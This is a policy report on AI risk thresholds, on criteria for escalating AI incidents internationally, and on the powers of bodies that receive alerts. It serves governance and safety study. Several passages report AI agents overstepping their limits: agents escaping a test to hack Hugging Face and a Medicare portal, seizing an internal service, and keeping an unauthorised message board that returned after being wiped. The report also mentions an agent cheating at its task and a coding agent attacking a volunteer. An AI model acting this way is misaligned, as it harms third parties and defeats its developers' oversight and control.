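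Now suppose the system would also save 50 lives a year by improving medical diagnoses. The average estimate implies one expected death a year, and even the pessimist's implies only ten, so comparing lives saved and lost would favour release. A government might still keep the limit, because the people at risk may not be the people who benefit, or because losing 1,000 people at once does damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Others would object to letting 50 people die each year to avoid an unlikely disaster. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

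### Who sets thresholds now

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what level of risk calls for intervention. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations that develop advanced AI promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), 27 countries and the EU also set a goal there of identifying thresholds for frontier AI risks. The companies' frameworks often cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. The governments have not yet agreed on a common threshold.

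Companies know their models best and can update a framework quickly, but they can also weaken it quickly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and that it included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, moved away from such firm commitments.

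By July, Anthropic had adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which relies on a safety roadmap and published risk reports and puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but it doesn't replace a commitment to stop.

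Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model, Astra, neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The rewrite may well have made the rules stricter, since OpenAI was also adding monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%. But a company that can rewrite its thresholds when a model is approaching them could also loosen them.

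On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all frontier developers share limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote the proposal, want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

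They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but companies would have to test their models on the same text, divided up in the same way, for their scores to be comparable. It also wouldn't directly measure whether a model can hack a website or tends to hide its actions. Extra training or better tools could make a model a much better agent without improving how well it predicts text.

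*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Should an international body set them?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argued for international thresholds before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* argues that the effects of advanced AI cross borders, and that countries already define thresholds together for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. National regulators would implement the AI thresholds.

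Another reason is that separate limits don't control the total risk. If 20 companies each ran a system exactly at the limit in the worked example, the chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people would be about one in 500 a year. Someone would have to assess all the systems together, which no company or national regulator is well placed to do.

One objection is that the science is immature. The respondents in 2024 agreed that there are no reliable methods for estimating AI risks (1.23) and that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). CFG proposes starting with interim thresholds based on expert judgement, as radiology and food safety have done where data were scarce. It suggests an upper limit on computing power, combined with abilities such as helping to synthesise dangerous biological material, self-replication and rewriting its own code. Interim thresholds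 seem reasonable if crossing one leads to closer testing. It would be much harder to defend banning a product because of a risk estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Participants at the OECD's meeting in Paris emphasised that thresholds also depend on values, and warned that a precise probability can hide the judgement behind it. Experts at the OECD's November 2024 meeting suggested separating the question of how large a risk is, which researchers can investigate, from the question of how much risk is tolerable, which is a moral and political choice. The UN Panel could help assess the size of a risk, but its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, so governments would have to decide how much risk to tolerate. They would probably disagree, since a country that expects to gain a lot from AI may accept more danger, including danger to its neighbours.

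Political rivalry makes agreement harder. In London, participants thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require cooperation between the United States and China. They thought starting with smaller steps, such as model laws and conditions in government contracts, was more practical than waiting for a treaty.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 4.6 months, as it has recently, it would grow about 37-fold in two years. A threshold that governments reviewed every two years could be far out of date for much of that time. Frequent reviews would help, but they would also give companies more chances to lobby for a looser rule. An international body could publish its reasons for every change and require stronger evidence to loosen a threshold than to tighten one.

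The most realistic first step is probably for countries to agree on a few capability thresholds that trigger modest requirements. A developer whose model might have crossed a threshold would have to notify its national authority and let outsiders test the model. Countries could agree to this without first agreeing on how many deaths are tolerable, and if they set a threshold too low, the main downside would be some unnecessary testing.

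## What signs should turn an AI incident into an international matter?

Most AI incidents need no attention outside the country where they happen. Officials in Nairobi don't need to know if a chatbot helps a student in Seoul cheat in an exam, but they might need to know if an agent breaks into a government website. An escalation indicator is an observable fact about an event that moves it to a higher level of authority. Unlike capability thresholds such as OpenAI's, which concern what a model could do, escalation indicators are applied to something that has already happened, often before anyone knows how bad it is.

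Other fields have used such indicators for years. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares eight existing systems and then draws up criteria for AI. Three of the eight are especially useful models.

### Disease, nuclear accidents and bank failures

Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a national office assesses a worrying outbreak with four questions:

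- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Countries must always report four diseases, regardless of the answers: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

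Officials don't have to establish the cause first. If a dozen patients in one town died of an unidentified pneumonia, officials could answer yes to the first two questions on the first day, and that would be enough. But "serious" and "unusual" are matters of judgement, and a government that fears trade restrictions has a reason to answer no.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident, such as Chernobyl). Its purpose is to help the public understand how serious an event is, not to determine when a country must notify others. That duty comes from a separate convention that governments adopted in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. A country must report a nuclear accident if radiation could have consequences across a border, even if the accident is mild at home.

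Keeping the rating separate from the duty to notify makes sense because severity takes time to establish. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later. A rule that required notification only at level 7 would have delayed notice to neighbouring countries by a month.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, relies on numbers. A failure of computer systems that affects a critical service can count as "major", and so reportable, when it crosses limits such as these:

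- more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- costs of more than €100,000

Firms must also check every month for small incidents with the same apparent cause and add up their effects over six months. For example, if a faulty update causes three outages that each affect 40,000 clients, no single outage crosses the client limit, but the total of 120,000 does.

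Numbers like these are quick to apply and hard to dispute. They work for banks because a bank knows how many of its customers can't log in, but an AI developer rarely knows how many people its chatbot has harmed.

### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues, who worked with the nonprofits Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, started with 27 possible criteria. They kept those that are relevant to the decision to escalate, have a precedent in another field, and are practical to assess with limited information. They dropped intent, for instance, because it is usually unclear early on whether someone caused an incident deliberately.

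The remaining eight form a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert" means sending other countries information or offering support. "Discard" means that no international action is needed, although a national authority may still need to act.

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor answers yes or no and records how confident they are. A confident no ends the process. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays open while someone looks for more.

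2. Is the system in scope? The EU AI Act excludes military systems, for example. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, so that severe incidents stay visible.

3. Has one of three dangers appeared? The assessor escalates at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. No harm needs to have occurred. These are the AI counterpart of smallpox and SARS.

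4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Incidents with the same root cause count together if they happen close enough in time. The limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models, because those links take longer to notice.

5. Has it caused severe harm? The assessor looks for harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 or 5 in any one category leads to escalation.

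6. Is it crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or the damage is permanent. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.

7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? This covers incidents that have stopped spreading. A yes leads to escalation.

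8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? If the event would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, the result is an alert. The assessor discards everything else.

Criterion 6 comes from experience with cyberattacks. In the SolarWinds hack, intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months while corrupted software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The NotPetya malware struck almost everywhere at once and did more than $10 billion of damage. In both cases, a rule based on accumulated damage would have triggered a response too late.

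For criterion 7, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the share of the original state that nobody can restore, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). The overall damage is

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the cost per affected person or organisation, *N* is the number affected and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose a corrupted model costs each of 1,000 clinics $10,000, 30% of the loss is permanent, and repairs cost $2 million. The damage is then $3 million plus $2 million, or $5 million.

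Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so assessors use the worst value that the early evidence allows. This is sensible because a government that underrates an incident may lose its chance to contain it. Assessors estimate *D* for four stages of recovery: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for every later stage.

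Criterion 6 seems too broad because it has no minimum level of harm. If the fake doctors advertising health products in the Balkans cost people money in two countries, the case would qualify for full international escalation. Much ordinary online fraud would also qualify. Requiring at least level 3 harm would remove many of these cases.

Dropping novelty was also questionable. One of the WHO's four questions is whether an event is "unusual or unexpected", which lets officials report something strange before they understand it. Gomez and colleagues reply that criteria 4 and 8 capture what matters about novelty. But under criterion 4, the assessor considers an incident without precedent on its own and gives it no extra weight.

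### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real incidents, most of them from the AI Incident Database. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
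| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which researchers found before any known misuse | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots appeared to worsen psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking | Escalate | Cross-border, permanent harm |
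| A coding agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated at scale |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |
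| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate | Combined harm of level 4 to 5 |
| A linked network planted false stories for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Harm of level 4 to 5 |

They also varied the details of each case to see when the outcome would change. If thieves had used the Moltbook tokens to move money, the alert would have become an escalation. If an AI system had helped the ricin suspect make the poison, criterion 3 would have required immediate escalation.

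Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case in their test because it was military, although they rated its harm at level 5, the highest in the set. This contradicts criterion 2, which has no exclusions. Israel disputes the reports that its officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. Under the criteria as written, six of the ten cases would probably have led to escalation. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding a way to refer military cases to another body.

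The ricin result doesn't quite fit the rules either. Nobody had established whether the suspect, a qualified doctor, had used AI, and criterion 1 keeps uncertain cases open. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a fourth outcome, "hold for investigation", which would solve this.

Escalation would not guarantee a good response. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the global response to the Grok deepfakes failed even though the case was easy, because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression.

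### Why current laws would miss some incidents

*Designing escalation criteria* identifies three features of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that could cause officials to miss serious incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a shorter version of the paper, adds a fourth.

An international response that waits for confirmed harm may come too late. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. By the time anyone confirms an injury, it may no longer be possible to contain the model. Gomez and Machado explain in their plain-language summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that criterion 3 is for cases where there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the danger to the harm. Developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them.

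Their example of this problem is the Canadian shooting. OpenAI closed the user's account for violent activity but did not call the police, because the case did not meet its standard for a credible and imminent threat. But the case does not meet their own criteria either, because AI did not cause the shooting. It is a good reason to improve the rules on when companies should warn the police, but it does little to support these eight criteria.

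Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Neither has anything like DORA's six-month rule, so many small harms with the same cause are not counted together. A developer can match incidents that involve its own technology, but finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires a central body that sees reports from all of them. That body could still miss some connections, because some incidents leave no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. This was true of three of the four incidents recorded in the database as part of the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors linked together.

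Some legal wording is also hard to apply in a hurry. One kind of serious incident under the EU Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer on a night shift can't test for. Gomez and colleagues want officials to agree on measurable substitutes in advance, such as the number of affected accounts. Companies might then watch the substitute and ignore violations it doesn't capture, so the legal definition should still apply when there is time to use it.

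The fourth feature, treating every harm as a single event, causes the most trouble for the Grok and psychological cases.

### Severity or spread?

Gomez and colleagues give conflicting explanations of why those two cases escalated. In one passage, they write that the severity criterion correctly caught the deepfakes once they considered the images together. In another, they write that neither case reached level 4 in any single category, that both escalated because the harm crossed borders, and that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

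The deepfakes' scores also differ, with a combined level of 3 in the appendix but 4 to 5 in the discussion. The appendix gives the psychological case a combined level of 4, citing deaths and hospitalisations. That should have ended the assessment at criterion 5, yet the appendix continues to criterion 6 and gives cross-border spread as the reason for escalation.

The outcome is the same on either account, but the reason for it could affect how the next case is handled. Suppose a chatbot available in only one country caused the same psychological harm. The case would escalate if the severity criterion works, but it might not if only the spread criterion does. A comparable financial disaster in that country would still escalate. Without escalation, other governments would miss a warning about a product that might reach them next.

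The scale itself is part of the problem. Its description of level 4 fits tangible losses better than distress, dependence or humiliation. It also has no way to combine scores across categories, so a case can score 3 for each of privacy, rights and toxic content and still not count as severe. Nor does the score depend on who the victims are. Nearly 10% of the Grok content that the research group AI Forensics recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but this did not affect the score.

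Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity rating when an incident affects children or other vulnerable people. Raising it by one level would have moved the deepfakes from 3 to 4, enough to escalate them on severity alone. This seems better than adding up categories, since one harm can easily fall under several categories and be counted more than once.

The psychological case is harder to rate because the description of level 5 mentions death, and lawsuits blame chatbots for several suicides. The rating therefore depends largely on whether the assessor accepts that the chatbot was a cause, which may be impossible to know for one person. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether a type of conversation leads to harm more often than a baseline, which is how researchers usually study risks that can't be proved in an individual case.

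The evidence of spread across countries is also weaker for ChatGPT. Regulators in 12 jurisdictions investigated the deepfakes, but OpenAI's worldwide estimate of affected ChatGPT users is not broken down by country, and most of the reported deaths and lawsuits are in the United States.

### Standing conditions and baseline alarms

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly half a million people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's sense of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. Milder forms appeared in one in 50 to one in 70. Neither finding establishes that the chatbot caused these problems, which are ongoing and involve no single event to report.

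The flowchart doesn't suit ongoing conditions. A chatbot used worldwide always crosses borders, so criterion 6 could require escalation every week indefinitely. Officials would soon ignore these escalations. If they dropped the case instead, they might not notice when the situation got worse.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring AI harms the way banks monitor card fraud. Because fraud never stops, banks track their normal losses and raise an alarm when losses rise too far above them. For AI, companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm. Developers would then measure those harms continuously, and someone would set the size of change that triggers escalation. The categories need to come first because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, so nobody can compare their figures.

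Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, of whom 7 in 10,000 normally show signs of serious distress. (These numbers are invented.) That figure usually varies by about 0.3 from week to week, so a regulator sets the alarm at 7.9 in 10,000, which is the baseline plus three times the usual variation.

| Situation | Rate per 10,000 | People | Does the alarm go off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 7.2 | 72,000 | No |
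| A sudden jump after an update | 8.4 | 84,000 | Yes |
| A rise of 0.1 every week for a year | 12.2 | 122,000 | In week 10, if the baseline stays at 7.0 |
| Twice as many users, at the same rate | 7.0 | 140,000 | No |

The slow rise shows why the baseline should not move automatically. If the regulator compared each week with the average of the previous four, the gap would always be 0.25, and the alarm would never go off, even after the rate had risen by 74%. Such a rise is a real possibility, since Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Doubling the number of users causes a different problem, which a second alarm on the total number of people would solve.

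An alarm could also go off because the company had improved its detection, so developers would need to run the old and new methods side by side for a while before changing the baseline.

The strongest objection is that a baseline treats existing harm as normal. In the example, 70,000 distressed people a week would never trigger the alarm. A baseline alarm can show that a product is getting worse, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with. Someone still has to decide that, and at present each developer in effect decides for itself.

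### How far to trust the test

Ten cases are too few to show how well the criteria work, and Gomez and colleagues chose and judged all ten. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers and want policymakers, developers and members of the public to repeat the exercise. They don't report having several people score each case separately, which would have shown how often assessors disagree. The severity scale is hard to apply consistently. In earlier work at MIT, a language model's ratings differed from people's 20% of the time.

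The cases aren't fully independent either, because the planted stories are part of the Russian campaign. One operation therefore accounts for two of the five escalations. Gomez and colleagues also picked cases to cover the most dangerous risks and to find the limits of their rules, so their sample doesn't show that half of all AI incidents need an international response.

The test was mainly a search for serious incidents that the criteria would miss, so it provides much less evidence about false alarms. A useful next step would be to have independent assessors apply the criteria to a few hundred ordinary entries from an incident database and count how many they would escalate. If the criteria escalated dozens of incidents a month, national offices would probably stop reading the notices.

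The time limits in criterion 4 need more work too. Investigators linked parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, well past the 90 days, and the framework has no way to reopen an old case.

### The Hugging Face incident under the criteria

Gomez and colleagues published their criteria in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The assessment below applies those criteria to the attack, but the judgments are this report's own.

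| Criterion | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause | Yes | The agents carried out the attack |
| 2. In scope | Yes | Nothing is excluded |
| 3. Immediate danger | Arguable | It depends on what counts as losing control |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, in hindsight | Another OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal about three weeks earlier |
| 5. Severe harm | Probably not | The agents took credentials, data and code, but nobody was hurt; level 3 seems about right |
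| 6. Crossing borders | Not clearly, on its own | The attack had stopped, and nobody had confirmed harm in a second country |
| 7. Permanent damage with effects abroad | None known | Hugging Face could replace credentials and secure its systems |
| 8. Near miss | Probably | Worse harm was possible, and other developers' agents could do the same |

The result is an escalation if the answer to criterion 3 is yes, and probably an alert if it is no.

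Gomez and colleagues summarize the loss-of-control trigger as covering an AI system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer", which these agents had done. Their full criterion is narrower and applies when the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, correct the system or shut it down. OpenAI could presumably have ended its test during the attack, but it didn't know the attack was happening.

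Experts disagreed about how to describe the event. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. Woodward is describing the agent's motive, but an agent that is only trying to pass a test can still be out of control under criterion 3, which depends on whether anyone can stop the system.

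The better answer to criterion 3 is yes, because a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't confirm that it can stop them. OpenAI also reports that the agents' unauthorised message board came back after it was wiped, so at least one attempt to correct the problem failed.

However, Gomez and colleagues might well have answered no. They decided that the coding agent in their test was still under control because its developer could intervene, although nobody had identified its operator or the model it used. By that standard, OpenAI was in control too. The criterion should define "confirmed" more clearly, for example by requiring the developer to have located every running copy and shown that it can stop them.

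OpenAI's agents also acted as a group, which the criteria barely cover. Gomez and colleagues distinguish agents that act alike because they share a model or training data, agents that follow a common organiser, and agents that influence one another. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through their message board, so stopping one agent would not have removed the ideas it had posted. Gomez and colleagues recommend adding such interactions to the conditions that trigger escalation, but their criterion 3 mentions networks of agents only in passing.

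The laws required less than either outcome. California decided that the incident fell below its threshold, and the EU's duty may not have applied. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Booth reports that the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, said the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the hack.

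Escalation would have changed little for Hugging Face by late July. A 24-hour reporting deadline, like the one countries have under the health regulations, would have fallen at about the time OpenAI told the public anyway. The criteria would have helped Australia more. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If unauthorised access to non-public data counts as harm, combining that breach with the Hugging Face attack under criterion 4 would have shown harm in two countries and triggered escalation under criterion 6. A 24-hour deadline would then have produced a warning about four weeks before OpenAI's email.

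The most useful time to escalate was even earlier, on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. This was six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An assessor who followed the criteria that day would probably have discarded the incident. The staff had repaired the service, which suggested that they could still intervene, and an overloaded internal service would hardly have seemed like a near miss for a level 4 disaster. A further trigger that raised an alert whenever an agent got out of a closed test environment would have caught the incident. OpenAI's staff could have checked for that without estimating any harm.

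## What happens after an alert, and who has the power to act?

If OpenAI's staff had sent an international alert on 5 July 2026, when they found agents in control of an internal service, no international body could have made the company stop its test. Other governments could have warned organisations such as Hugging Face and asked the US government to step in, but no more. The effect of an alert depends on the powers of whoever receives it. This table orders the main ones from weakest to strongest:

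| Power | Who has it now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inform others of a danger | The UN Panel, the OECD, countries that have joined the nuclear notification convention | Recipients may do nothing |
| Convene governments or experts | The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN Security Council | A meeting can end without a decision |
| Recommend an action | WHO, the Financial Stability Board | Nobody has to follow the advice |
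| Inspect a site or system | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the EU's AI Office | Covers only those bound by a treaty or law |
| Order a halt | National governments, the European Commission within the EU market, in principle the Security Council | Governments can act only within their own jurisdiction, and five countries can veto a Security Council order |

The international bodies that deal with AI mostly have the weakest powers. The UN Panel is not even allowed to recommend policies. National governments give the orders to stop. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the United States completely halted the release of an Anthropic model in June 2026.

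Weak powers can still be useful. A warning that lists stolen passwords lets their owners change them within minutes, while an inspection could take weeks.

### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO has the best-known procedure for turning an alert into action. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts before making the final decision alone.

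WHO can ask a country to verify news stories and other unofficial accounts of an outbreak without waiting for its government to report one, and the country must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would have let an international body question the US government about Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, before anyone knew whose agent was responsible.

After declaring an emergency, WHO's director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on testing travellers or vaccinating health workers. They expire after three months unless he renews them, and are not binding on countries. When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against restricting travel and trade, but many governments closed their borders.

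Such restrictions can hurt the country that gave the warning. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if a country reported a dangerous AI agent, other governments could shut its companies out of their markets, which would give the next country a reason not to report.

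WHO's members added a higher tier in 2024, and it took effect in September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- it is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds, or could exceed, the capacity of their health systems
- it causes, or could cause, substantial social or economic disruption
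- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action across the whole of government and society

WHO can use the higher tier to warn governments that a situation is worse than an ordinary emergency, but its recommendations remain non-binding. The United States rejected the amendments.

Negotiators also discussed a lower tier, a formal early warning short of an emergency, but dropped it. For AI, the lower tier would probably be more useful. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's committee declined three times to recommend declaring an emergency before doing so in July 2019. After the third meeting, its acting chair said there was little to gain and a lot to lose from a declaration. Experts who can choose only between an emergency and nothing may wait too long. This is one reason to have the separate "alert" outcome that Gomez and colleagues propose for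 AI incidents.

### What Chernobyl changed

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted after Chernobyl, requires countries only to inform others of an accident, and sets out in detail how they should do so. It doesn't give anyone the power to shut down a reactor.

The Soviet Union did not announce the explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear power station. Under the convention, a country must now immediately notify the states that an accident may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, then details such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures it plans. Each country names a point of contact available around the clock.

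The duty covers reactors, nuclear fuel and radioactive waste, among other things, but not nuclear weapons. A separate article lets countries report other accidents voluntarily, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty said they would do so. An AI convention could treat military systems the same way. A voluntary promise is weak, but it is better than a clause that excludes the military altogether.

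The details of the convention would transfer to AI quite well. A developer's logs can show which systems an agent entered, so the developer's government would know whom to notify. But the convention does not mention penalties, and that matters more for AI than for nuclear power. A large release of radiation sets off detectors in neighbouring countries, so a government that hides one will probably be caught. An AI agent can copy files from a foreign ministry without setting off any alarm. A reactor's operator also knows when it has exploded, whereas a developer may not notice for weeks that its agent has entered a foreign system, as happened with the Medicare portal.

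### Scientists who can start an investigation

The EU has gone further by letting scientists formally prompt a regulator to act. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN Panel. Under Article 90, the EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties.

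The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern, and give a contact at the company. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can then take several steps:

1. It informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states.
2. It can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 to demand information and evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts.
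3. Under Article 93, it can request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The request is backed by a fine, and for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information that the panel needs for its work. The UN Panel has no such route to company data.

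The scientists can only start this process. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it is free to do nothing. There are good reasons for that discretion, since the panel might be wrong or the Office might already be investigating. But the Commission also has to consider trade relations with the United States, and a company's home government could press it to ignore an alert. Publishing every alert after a fixed delay, along with the Office's response, would make such pressure easier to spot.

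Another weakness is that many of these powers concern models on the EU market. A recall would not have stopped an unreleased model in OpenAI's internal test, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such a model.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments described it slightly differently, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

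| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super Intelligence" here means AI. President Trump dislikes the term "AI", and US documents have adopted his replacement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the new name, but that the State Council's English text kept "AI". The difference would matter if a US official later argued that an "SI incident" must involve a system far more capable than people, as "superintelligence" normally implies. A shared definition would close this loophole.

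Trump and Xi did not seem equally worried about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi believes the technology must develop under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

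EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments said in November they were developing a direct alert channel for serious incidents involving either country's models. They also planned to exchange good practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. The alert channel was still a proposal then.

These statements don't define a "serious" incident, name the offices that would run the channel or set a deadline for replies. It is also unclear when a model counts as a country's own. If criminals in Brazil used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, China might reasonably say that it knew nothing about the attack, but the United States might expect a warning if the developer had known of the weakness.

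The United States and China have more to lose from a misunderstanding than from a late report. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power grid. China would see an intrusion from the United States and might assume that the US government was behind it. With a quick message, the United States could explain that it was an accident, tell Chinese engineers what to look for and say whether the agent was still running.

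But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The sender would probably have to share some of the agent's logs to be believed, but these could reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it had found. The two sides could agree in advance on a minimum set of evidence, such as the times of the intrusion and the addresses of the computers involved, which the victim could check against its own records.

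Such an agreement can be very specific. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow set out the route of the cable, a back-up radio link and the number of teleprinters at each end. A hotline also works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular test messages would show whether the AI channel worked, and a deadline for acknowledging messages would make a missing reply easier to interpret.

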